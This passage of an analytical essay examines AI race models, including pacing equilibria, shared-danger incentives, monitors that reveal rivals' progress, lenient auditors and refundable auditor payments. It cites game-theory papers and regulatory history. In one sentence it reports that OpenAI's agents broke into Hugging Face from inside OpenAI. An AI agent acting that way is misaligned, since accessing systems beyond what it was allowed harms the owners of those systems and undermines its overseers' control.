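The result also doesn't count against the AI Futures Project's proposal, which combines a 25 percent safety requirement of its own with a requirement to use at least 70 percent of computing power for outside customers. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, apart from any that companies pass off as safety work. Third-party auditors would check the shares, so private oversight would enforce a limit on the speed of AI development.

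Audits might make safety work more effective without adding to it, for example by catching faults that a developer's own staff missed. In Gan's calculation closest to this case, developers learn a quarter more from safety research. If they kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. The speedup removes about a quarter of the benefit, and as much as a third in versions with larger improvements.

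Gan concludes that the White House accord, which requires audits but doesn't limit speed, wouldn't slow the race. That follows from the model, but it is a criticism only of the accord's effect on speed. Audits still make the race safer in the model, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the accord's monitoring would work.

Publishing research would do more to slow developers down. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so nobody could get ahead. In the model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. According to Gan, real publication would fall short because developers would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish. Publication is also close to the opposite of what developers want from oversight,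 since they have tried to stop outside assessors from revealing trade secrets.

### When one developer slows down alone

In Gan's model, rivals only partly follow a developer that slows its research. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the share under a common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the one that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. If the developer cuts only to 10 percent, its rivals slow to 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent.

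Rivals may even speed up in response to a small cut by one developer. Their response depends on *Z*/*B*, the ratio of the prize to what each company is worth without it. They slow down if this ratio is larger than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In Gan's baseline both numbers are 3, so a very small cut has no effect on rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They and Gan agree that restraint can spread but differ on how far, and the answer depends on assumptions about the prize that nobody can check yet.

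Developers in Gan's model also can't react to one another month by month, because each chooses one pace for the whole takeoff. People do seem to react. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which pairs of people played a development race. In each round a player could move safely, or move 50 percent faster and raise the risk of losing everything if they won. Players' later choices varied with what their opponent had just done and whether they were ahead or behind. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two higher levels of risk they compared. If companies behave similarly, visible restraint or haste could spread further than Gan calculates. But each player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a shared danger.

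Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied between models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a language model playing a game has no company to lose, and some of the models had trouble tracking the state of the race.

### From speed to the choice to join

Gan's model is about how fast developers go. The developers in it never decide whether to accept an auditor, so any conclusion about private oversight is an inference beyond the paper.

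Suppose an outside check delays a developer's takeoff by a month and reduces the danger as much as a month of slower research would. At Gan's racing pace, a developer that is the only one to accept the check loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff through the delay and gains about the same amount from the lower risk of catastrophe. It roughly breaks even, so any further loss, such as the auditor's fee or a leaked secret, would make it refuse. If all three developers undergo the check, each loses only 0.25 percent through the delay and gains about 8.3 percent from the lower risk, which leaves it about 8 percent ahead and easily able to pay the fee.

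On these numbers, waiting costs a developer 11 times as much when its rivals don't wait. For a company with an expected payoff of $500 billion, the month's delay would cost about $14 billion if it waited alone and $1.25 billion if its rivals waited too. Both figures exceed the $1.1 billion that the transformative developer in the earlier example could gain from Ball's certificate. A safe harbor of that size would therefore do little to offset the delay, but it could change the decision of a developer that was close to breaking even.

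The inference depends on the check making the world safer. If the auditor finds nothing and the developer learns nothing during the month, the developer has paid the fee and delayed its release for no gain in safety. It would then refuse to be the only developer checked. It would accept a check on all developers only if the other benefits, such as easier sales, were worth more than the fee and the value lost by earning its profits a month later.

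Developers' competitive incentive to resist an audit also depends on the audit delaying research as well as sales. In the model, they compete only over when they complete their takeoff, so an audit that delayed only the release of a finished AI system would give them little competitive reason to resist. However, it would also do less to address the dangers of internal use.

Finally, the payoff leaves out ordinary rewards for caution, such as avoiding lawsuits before the end of the takeoff and winning business from hospitals or banks that prefer an audited supplier. These rewards would make a developer more willing to join than the calculation implies, as long as it still cared about them.

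## When shared danger makes restraint profitable

A developer that would refuse to slow down alone may still want everyone to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) started from this exchange. In a second paper that September, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without being forced to.

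### Racing and pacing

In the second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms developing AI. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety, which stands for whatever lets people handle more capable AI, such as alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than full speed. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits, however careful the other firm had been.

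A firm's profit rises at a rate *a* with its own progress and falls at a rate *b* with its rival's. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together. The hazard, *h*, is roughly the chance of disaster per year. It can grow as the gap between capability and safety widens, but in the simplest case it is constant above the threshold.

A racing firm always develops at full speed. Two pacing firms that start level at the safety threshold both advance at speed *g*, so they never enter the danger zone. If one speeds up, the other races after it. Both firms know this, so they hold back without needing a contract.

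A profit that grows forever is worth 1 / (*r* − growth rate) times the current year's profit, where *r* is the discount rate. A constant hazard works like extra discounting. When both firms race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*. When both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but there is no hazard. The two options are therefore worth

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

racing: 1 / (*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

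and pacing is worth more when

*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

Restraint is profitable for the firms when the yearly chance of disaster is larger than the yearly profit growth they give up by holding back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 0.5, *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.15. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race and 5 percent when both pace, so the cutoff hazard is 0.05. The values in the table are multiples of the current year's profit.

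| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The cutoff doesn't depend on the discount rate, because caring less about future profits reduces the value of racing and pacing alike. This matters for Leicht's worry, because a developer that expects ordinary business to end soon has the same reason to pace as a patient one. The penalty is the disaster itself, so it doesn't depend on a working court. However, impatience does favor racing if the hazard rises as the race goes on, because the worst danger then comes later.

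When safety research is faster, restraint slows firms down less. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing firms could move almost as fast as racing ones, and the cutoff would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. Like Gan's developers, pacing firms speed up when safety research improves, but they don't outpace it.

But the firms may start past the threshold, with capability already ahead of safety. Restraint then means pausing until safety catches up, and the firms earn no growth and remain in danger while they wait. With a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety took less than about 2.3 years to catch up. Otherwise, both would do better by racing on. So if firms wait too long to slow down, pausing may no longer benefit them.

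### Why expectations about the rival matter

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.10 in the example. When a rival always races, a firm slightly ahead of it can slow to the speed of safety and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. But the leader then gives up part of the growth from its own progress and gets nothing in return from the rival, so it gains only if the hazard is larger than that lost growth.

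Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. If a firm expects its rival to pace, breaking away would start a race that leaves both worse off. If it expects an evenly matched rival to race, slowing down would lose ground without making anyone safer, because the rival will push capability past the threshold anyway. At a hazard of 0.08, two firms that distrust each other could race forever even though pacing would make each of them 30 percent more valuable.

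*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler model, in which two countries each choose once whether to accelerate. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Before the shared loss is subtracted, accelerating then gains the country 20 percent of 80, or 16. If the loss is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is above 16, mutual caution is also stable. But mutual acceleration is stable however large the loss is, because a country whose rival accelerates will suffer it either way.

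In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. One is trust, meaning the probability that a developer assigns to its rival cooperating. The other four concern payoffs, and they change how high that probability must be for the developer to cooperate too.

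The earlier prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3 if both developers accept oversight, 1 if both refuse, 5 for refusing alone and 0 for accepting alone, so each developer did better by refusing, however much it trusted the other. Suppose the shared danger cuts the payoff for refusing alone from 5 to 2. A developer then does better by accepting if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to accept. The table starts from these new payoffs and changes one at a time.

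| Condition | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 50% |
| More to gain if both accept | 3 rises to 4 | 33% |
| Less to lose by accepting alone | 0 rises to 0.5 | 33% |
| Less to gain by refusing alone | 2 falls to 1 | 33% |
| A worse result if both refuse | 1 falls to 0.5 | 33% |

Ordinary incentives can help meet several of these conditions. For example, a customer who pays more for an audited model reduces what a developer loses by accepting oversight alone. Lawsuits and audits might therefore be enough to make a developer choose restraint, even if they are far too weak to outweigh the prize for winning a race. Askell and colleagues also point out that trust tends to reinforce itself, as distrust does, because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival more reason to trust it back.

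### Hidden progress and the value of a monitor

Developers usually learn what a rival's models can do only when the rival releases them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the new model. A firm that abandons restraint can race for the whole delay before its rival responds. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap. With *g* at 0.5, two years of hidden racing gives a firm a permanent lead equal to one year of full-speed work.

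The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by breaking away. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't survive even a short delay. Between the two cutoffs, it can survive delays up to a limit, which in the example is about 2.1 years at a hazard of 0.06 and 8.2 years at 0.08. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay.

Delays of several years seem harmless only because the example describes a slow-growing business. If every rate in it except *g* were ten times as high, profits would nearly triple each year while both firms raced, which is closer to the recent growth of AI companies' revenue. The discount rate would also suit a developer that expects the present market to last only months. The longest delays would shrink to a tenth, or about 2.6 months for a hazard of 0.6 and 10 months for 0.8. Frontier developers can plausibly keep a model to themselves for 2.6 months.

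An outside monitor could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. In the fast version of the example, with a hazard of 0.6, two firms can't sustain pacing if their progress stays hidden for three months. If a monitor cut the delay to one month, they could sustain it, and pacing would be worth 10 percent more to each firm than racing. For a company worth $500 billion in a race, the gain would be $50 billion, far more than the transformative developer in the earlier example could gain from Ball's certificate.

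Shared danger is probably the best reason for a self-interested developer to want private oversight. The developer accepts scrutiny of its own work in exchange for what the monitor reveals about its rival. It therefore has little reason to accept a monitor unless its rival does too, since an unmonitored rival could still race ahead undetected.

Unlike an ordinary safety auditor, the monitor would have to measure how capable a firm's internal models are and report quickly to the firm's rivals. In the fast version, an annual audit like the one Illinois requires would be too slow at a hazard of either 0.6 or 0.8. But the monitor might need to disclose only whether a firm had kept to the agreed pace, which would reveal far less than a full report. That could ease the worry about trade secrets that has led Anthropic to redact METR's findings.

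A monitor makes restraint possible but can't guarantee it. With any delay in this version of the model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however great the danger, so the firms would still hold back only if they expected each other to. The model also treats internal AI systems as harmless and unprofitable until deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, and developers use their best systems to speed up research. If hidden systems speed up research, a hidden lead would grow, and pacing would break down at even shorter delays.

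Faster detection can backfire when firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop only for good, and suppose that a firm's rival might be a type that never stops. Two ordinary firms could plan to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting.

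In one example, the danger is so high that a race would probably end in disaster within a year, and a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race. Below about 0.6 years, they no longer always race, because the news arrives soon enough for a firm to gain by stopping first if it expects even an ordinary rival to keep racing until it sees someone else stop. Slightly improving a poor monitor could therefore make things worse, though a very good monitor would help.

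### When firms see little danger or disagree about it

The argument for restraint is weaker if firms think the danger is low. In the fast version of the example, the lower cutoff is a hazard of 0.5, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster each year. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, collects what company leaders have said about the risk. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. Even if all of a 10 percent risk fell within a single year, the hazard would be about 0.1. A hazard of 0.1 is enough for pacing in the slow version but far too low in the fast one, unless safety research moved at about 90 percent of full speed.

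The forum post is more optimistic, because it counts what a disaster would mean to a person. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. Building alone brings a gain *W* if it goes well and a loss *D* if it ends in disaster, while nothing changes if neither side builds. A side that expects the other to hold back should hold back too if the chance of disaster is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

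If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to justify restraint. But a company can lose only what it is worth. For a company worth $500 billion that could gain $1 trillion by winning, the chance of disaster would have to be above 67 percent. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for an executive who fears dying than for a company that only wants to protect its shareholders. Even the executive might not favor restraint, because, as one commenter noted, fast progress might also save that person from dying of old age.

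Disagreement about the hazard can start a race even when one firm is very worried. Suppose that in the slow version one firm believes the hazard is 0.08 and its rival believes it is 0.03. The rival thinks racing is worth 12.5 and pacing 10, so it races. The worried firm knows that slowing down wouldn't stop the rival, so it races too, although it thinks the race is worth only 7.7. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. A less cautious company sees little downside to abandoning restraint, so a cautious one expects its rival to do so and fears what will happen if that rival gets ahead.

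A firm may also want to deploy first because it believes it is safer than its competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this incentive the "saviour premium". Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $1 trillion, and it thinks its own system has a 95 percent chance of being safe but its rival's only 85 percent. Deploying first is then worth an extra $100 billion to the developer, because it expects this to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The worse the developer thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to win, so concern about safety can make a race faster. The paper cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified racing in roughly this way.

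A trusted auditor could reduce both kinds of disagreement by giving the firms common evidence about how dangerous their systems are. But if the evidence showed that one developer was much more careless than the other, the careful one would have more reason to hurry.

Very high danger might also weaken the incentive for restraint if stopping development doesn't remove the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider AI models that stay dangerous after development ends. Suppose one more advance adds a percentage point to the yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm that previously faced no hazard would lose 17 percent of its value, but one that already faced a 15 percent hazard would lose only 5 percent. They call this having "nothing left to lose". This effect doesn't arise in their pacing model when safety research can catch up soon, because waiting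 then removes the danger.

### Survivors, larger groups and sudden breakthroughs

The risk of a disaster restrains a firm only if the firm expects the disaster to hurt it too. In the slow version with a hazard of 0.08, a firm would prefer racing if it thought it had more than a 38 percent chance of keeping its profits after a disaster. Such a chance is hard to imagine for human extinction but easy to imagine for smaller disasters. If governments responded to an accident by banning frontier models, Anthropic would lose most of its business, while Google would still have search advertising. Abraham and colleagues note a similar limit in their own model, since one country may be better than another at pushing the risks onto others.

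Restraint is also harder when firms are unequal. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let its rival catch up, which it will do only if its lead is small enough. In the slow version with a hazard of 0.08, a leader at the safety threshold would wait for a rival less than about four years of full-speed work behind, and would otherwise keep racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for leading are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

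Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers focus on two firms, but there are more than two frontier developers. Part of the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups if every firm sees immediately when another stops, because each stop then prompts the next. If firms find out more slowly, each has to trust more rivals as the group grows. A developer that is 90 percent confident that each of four rivals will stop should be only 66 percent confident that all four will, if their choices are independent. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the danger depends on how many firms are near the frontier, one firm's exit could encourage the others to continue by reducing the risk they face.

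The most important condition is that rivals have time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, but Gan's developers each fix one pace in advance, so they can't answer a rival's restraint with restraint. The players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* can't respond in time either, because the model covers only the last moment of the race, when a rival is about to deploy an equally risky system anyway. Askell and colleagues anticipated this problem and part of Leicht's worry in 2019, when they warned that very rapid progress could outpace liability law and turn a repeated game into something closer to a single round.

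An approaching breakthrough can also favor restraint. In a version of their model where AGI might arrive in any round, Abraham and colleagues show that ordinary profits matter less as its arrival becomes more likely. The choice between racing and restraint then depends mainly on whether the shared harm from a disaster is larger than the expected gain from getting ahead. A developer that thinks the harm is larger becomes more willing to hold back as AGI approaches, provided it still expects its rival to do the same. One that thinks the gain is larger becomes harder to restrain.

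## Whether private auditors would be strict

A developer that doesn't want an audit to slow it down can look for a lenient auditor instead of refusing oversight. In the earlier example of Ball's certificate, the transformative developer stayed out mainly because waiting for the audit would cost it $5 billion. Suppose a lenient auditor reduced that cost to $1 billion. The total cost of joining would fall to $1.05 billion, just below the $1.1 billion benefit, so the developer would join and get the same legal protection as a company that had a thorough audit. Joining a scheme is therefore weak evidence that the scheme restrains the developer.

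### A duty to buy oversight

Ball took much of his inspiration from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and from Jack Clark, who first proposed competing private regulators for AI when Clark worked at OpenAI. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) want the government to decide what outcomes it requires, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and to license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, check compliance and perhaps collect fines.

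This duty is the main difference from Ball's scheme, which developers can decline to join. A strict private body in Ball's scheme can lose a client to a more lenient competitor or to no oversight at all, while in a regulatory market the client can only go to a competitor. The duty therefore keeps developers from openly refusing oversight, but it gives a developer that would have stayed out of Ball's scheme a strong reason to look for the most lenient regulator.

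Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not leniency, because all of them must achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licenses. That works well when the government can measure the outcomes, as with car accidents, but it can't count bioweapon attacks that haven't happened. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that a panel of experts judge whether a company's tests justify high confidence that terrorists couldn't use a model to make certain toxins. If the panel can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one, companies will probably choose the superficial one because it is cheaper. Many of the dangers that worry Leicht are similarly rare, severe and hard to measure in advance.

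The small number of frontier developers makes private regulators less likely to be strict. Clark and Hadfield (2020) warned in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that two or three developers could not easily sustain a competitive market of regulators. Even with six developers split evenly among three regulators, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its income. Clark and Hadfield want switching to be easy so that regulators have to keep improving, but this also strengthens a developer's threat to leave a regulator it finds too strict.

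### When the client pays

Critics of licensed verifiers object most strongly that developers would choose and pay them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to accept low standards. The essay proposes relying on mandatory insurance instead.

Some supporters of private oversight share part of the worry. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. It prefers government-licensed evaluators, with rules to protect their financial independence. Such rules could forbid an auditor from owning shares in a client or selling it other services, but the problem would remain if the auditor still needed the client's fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors are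 small organizations, which makes them vulnerable to this dependence.

Credit ratings are the best-known warning that private auditors may not be strict. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, so the agencies had reason to be accurate. In the 1930s US regulators began to write the grades into their rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In the 1970s the agencies started charging the borrowers instead. A borrower needed a good grade to sell its bonds to banks and pension funds, and could sell them just as well if the grade was undeserved.

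Clark and Hadfield recount that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave an Orange County, California, bond their highest rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight. A congressional inquiry squarely blamed the agencies for the collapse.

A developer that buys a certificate for protection in court needs only to pass the audit, whereas a hospital that relies on the audit to choose a safe supplier wants it to be accurate. Adding legal benefits to a certificate may therefore attract more developers while making them care less about the quality of the audit.

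Still, payment by clients may not have been the whole problem with credit ratings. Clark and Hadfield put most of the blame on a lack of supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approved the agencies. The SEC also shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC more power but barred it from regulating the methods behind the ratings. Reputation didn't reliably make the agencies stricter either. According to research that Clark and Hadfield cite, Standard & Poor's recovered from a series of embarrassing errors by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

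Medical devices may be a more hopeful example. Since 2017, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US have let manufacturers hire one private auditor whose report they all accept. The manufacturer pays the auditor, but regulators watch some of the audits to check the auditor's work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. That growth shows that manufacturers like the program, but not that its auditors are strict. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

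A government also needs staff to supervise private auditors. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do some safety checks on its behalf. In fiscal year 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 such people and reviewed the work of 9 of them. Private AI auditors, unlike these employees, would be independent of the companies they check, but a government that can't hire enough AI experts to inspect developers may also struggle to inspect the auditors.

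### Whether a government would revoke the license

Ball anticipated that developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. His safeguard is that the government can revoke a negligent regulator's license, and all its clients then lose their protection from lawsuits. In his example, companies A and B both choose a regulator known to be lax. If B's models cause a major harm and the regulator loses its license, A loses its protection too. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator, even if it expects to cause no harm itself.

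The threat could work for an ordinary product. In the earlier example, delay costs the ordinary developer $200 million, so a lenient auditor that cut this cost by four-fifths would save the developer $160 million. Losing the certificate would cost the developer up to $575 million in benefits. The developer would choose a strict auditor if it thought the lenient one had more than about a 28 percent chance of losing its license in time to wipe out those benefits.

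The transformative developer would save $4 billion by choosing the lenient auditor and could lose at most $1.1 billion, so it would choose that auditor even if it were certain the government would later revoke the license. As with the decision to join, the value of speed matters more than doubts about the courts.

A government might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants to reserve it for serious misconduct. If three leading developers used the same lax body, the government would have to remove protection from all three at once, including any that had behaved well. Ball warns that every month matters in AI development and that one bad court ruling could set the American industry back. Officials who shared that worry would be reluctant to expose most of the industry to lawsuits. Developers would be safer from revocation if they all chose the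 same lax body, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

Credit-rating agencies had similar protection. So many financial rules depended on their ratings that the SEC could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval. However, revoking an auditor's approval under Ball's scheme wouldn't shut any developer down, because the auditor's clients would only return to the ordinary tort law that already applies to companies outside the scheme. In a regulatory market, developers need a licensed regulator to operate lawfully, so a government that revoked a license would probably have to give them time to find a new regulator. The government could instead suspend a license or attach conditions to it, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, and these milder penalties would be easier to use.

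The threat may work better on the auditor than on the developer. An auditor doesn't get the rewards of building transformative AI first, and it has no business without a license. But a developer that could save $4 billion, about three times FINRA's whole budget, could afford to offer its auditor a great deal. The offer could be consulting work, as with Arthur Andersen and Enron, rather than a bribe. Ball suggests requiring staff at private bodies to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. Those rules would help with personal conflicts of interest but not with the body's own need for clients.

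### How to pay for thorough audits

A government could make auditors less dependent on their clients by paying the auditors itself. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) model which kind of payment would make auditors thorough, using 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Every company in the model must have an auditor, but the government can't tell directly whether an auditor is any good.

Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, but it loses 1 unit of money before any government payment. A superficial auditor never catches one and breaks even. The companies see which kind of auditor they have and then compete in pairs to finish a new AI system. A company can take precautions always, never, or only if its auditor is thorough.

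Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out the company's gains. If an auditor catches the company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one. The prize for finishing first is worth 100 times as much per period as precautions cost. The table gives one company's payoff under Bova et al.'s formulas, leaving out some short-term earnings that don't affect the results.

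| Situation | Superficial auditors | Thorough auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are safe | 49 | 49 |
| The company is safe and its rival is unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Both companies are unsafe | 30 | 25 |

With superficial auditors, two unsafe companies each get 30, and a company that became safe alone would get −1. With thorough auditors, a company that becomes safe alone raises its payoff from 25 to 39. Its rival then does better by becoming safe too, and both end up with 49. Both companies are therefore better off with thorough auditing, which fits the earlier finding that developers may want a check that applies to everyone, even if they would refuse to face it alone.

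The government has to persuade auditors to accept the cost of being thorough. Bova et al. consider a payment of 1.2 per company. The next table shows an auditor's profit under three ways of paying it, when companies are safe only if their auditor is thorough.

| How the government pays | Thorough auditor | Superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
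| Every auditor, but it takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe conduct | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying all auditors equally fails because a superficial auditor gets the same payment without the cost of a thorough audit. Paying only for catches also fails. Companies behave well when they see that their auditor is thorough, so a thorough auditor catches nobody and earns nothing, however large the bounty. Taking money back works because an auditor earns money for clients that behave and loses money for misconduct it failed to notice.

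In Bova et al.'s model, auditors and companies learn by imitation instead of working this out in advance. Each sometimes looks at another member of its own group and may copy that member's strategy. It is more likely to do so the higher the strategy's payoff, with at least a 90 percent chance if the payoff is one standard deviation above its own. Very rarely, an auditor or company tries a new strategy at random, which either dies out or spreads to its whole group. Bova et al. calculate the share of time that the two groups spend in each combination of strategies over the long run.

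When the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe companies, thorough auditors find nobody to catch and stop investing in thoroughness. Companies then stop taking precautions. An auditor that tries being thorough again loses money because its clients behave safely, so auditors and companies almost never leave this state. When the government can take its payment back, auditors are thorough much more often and companies are safer. The improvement is incomplete because companies sometimes drift into being safe whatever their auditor does. Superficial auditors then keep their payments, auditors stop investing in thoroughness, and unsafe conduct can return.

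The payment must be larger than the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 in this example. This probably explains why, in the paper, the whole system breaks down when the government turns 20 percent of the payment into a bounty for catches, but can survive at 10 percent. The payment is 1.2, so a 20 percent bounty leaves 0.96, slightly too little to cover the cost, while a 10 percent bounty leaves 1.08.

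The government must also find out when an auditor has missed misconduct. Bova et al. assume that it always does. If it discovered only half of these cases, a superficial auditor would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. If it discovered one case in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10. A government that can't observe what happens inside frontier developers might therefore have to pay a lot for thorough audits, or wait until an accident reveals which auditors were superficial.

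In the model, a public regulator with the same 60 percent detection rate deters more unsafe conduct than private auditors do, because it is always thorough. Bova et al. still favor private auditors when the danger is uncertain, since a public regulator also slows companies down where the risk is too low to justify it. With a speed advantage of 1.5, companies skip precautions against their joint interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, precautions are a waste in the model unless a disaster would also hurt outsiders. A disaster involving transformative AI plainly could, and audits do much better in the model when Bova et al. include large harms to outsiders.

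The model is less reassuring about frontier developers. The payments work less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are fewer than 10 at the frontier. The model also assumes that auditors are assigned, so companies can't shop for a lenient one, and that companies can't reward auditors for approval. Bova et al. warn that if the prize for being first is large enough, such rewards could outweigh anything the government offers. The refundable payment solves the problem of lazy auditors, but Leicht is worried about developers with a great deal to gain from compliant ones.

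### When weak rules make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak safety requirement can make AI less safe than having no requirement. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it. Both can spend money on making the product safer, which raises the revenue they share because customers value safety.

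Suppose, with invented numbers, that revenue is 4 times the product's final safety level and the two companies split it equally. Each spends the square of the safety it adds. With no rules, each adds 1, so the product's safety level is 2 and each company makes a profit of 3. Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to bring the product up to a safety level of 1.6.

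The general developer no longer needs to add any safety, since the specialist has to reach 1.6 anyway. By adding none, the general developer saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.8 in revenue, so it earns 3.2. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. The law has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires. Below 1.5, the general developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so nothing changes. A minimum slightly above 2 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum can backfire whenever, without regulation, the general developer spends something on safety and the specialist makes a profit. These conditions are easy to meet. In one of their examples, with three specialists in different fields, a minimum for specialists alone makes the product less safe in two of the three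 fields.

Setting a safety minimum for both companies can avoid the problem. If the general developer must add at least 1.1 and the final product must reach 2.2, each company adds 1.1 and earns 3.19, so the product is safer and both companies are better off. Each wants the other to spend more on safety, and the law makes their commitments to do so credible.

The model has strict penalties for anyone who falls short, but no private auditors. It is mainly a warning against checking hospitals, banks and other companies that adapt AI while leaving frontier developers unchecked. Most proposals for private oversight avoid this problem because they target the developers themselves. When a developer uses an AI model internally, there is also no specialist to fix what the developer neglects.

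Ball's scheme could also backfire if auditors are lenient. A certified developer would then give up little and still get the protection from lawsuits. Short of gross misconduct, it could have less reason to prevent misuse than a developer with no certificate.

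## What developers have done, 2023 to December 2026

If Leicht is right, we should expect developers to loosen their safety commitments as they get closer to a transformative system, especially the commitments that could delay it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to look for this pattern, because the company has published every version since 2023 and explained most of the changes. This openness also makes Anthropic easier to criticize than companies that promised less.

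### The promise to pause

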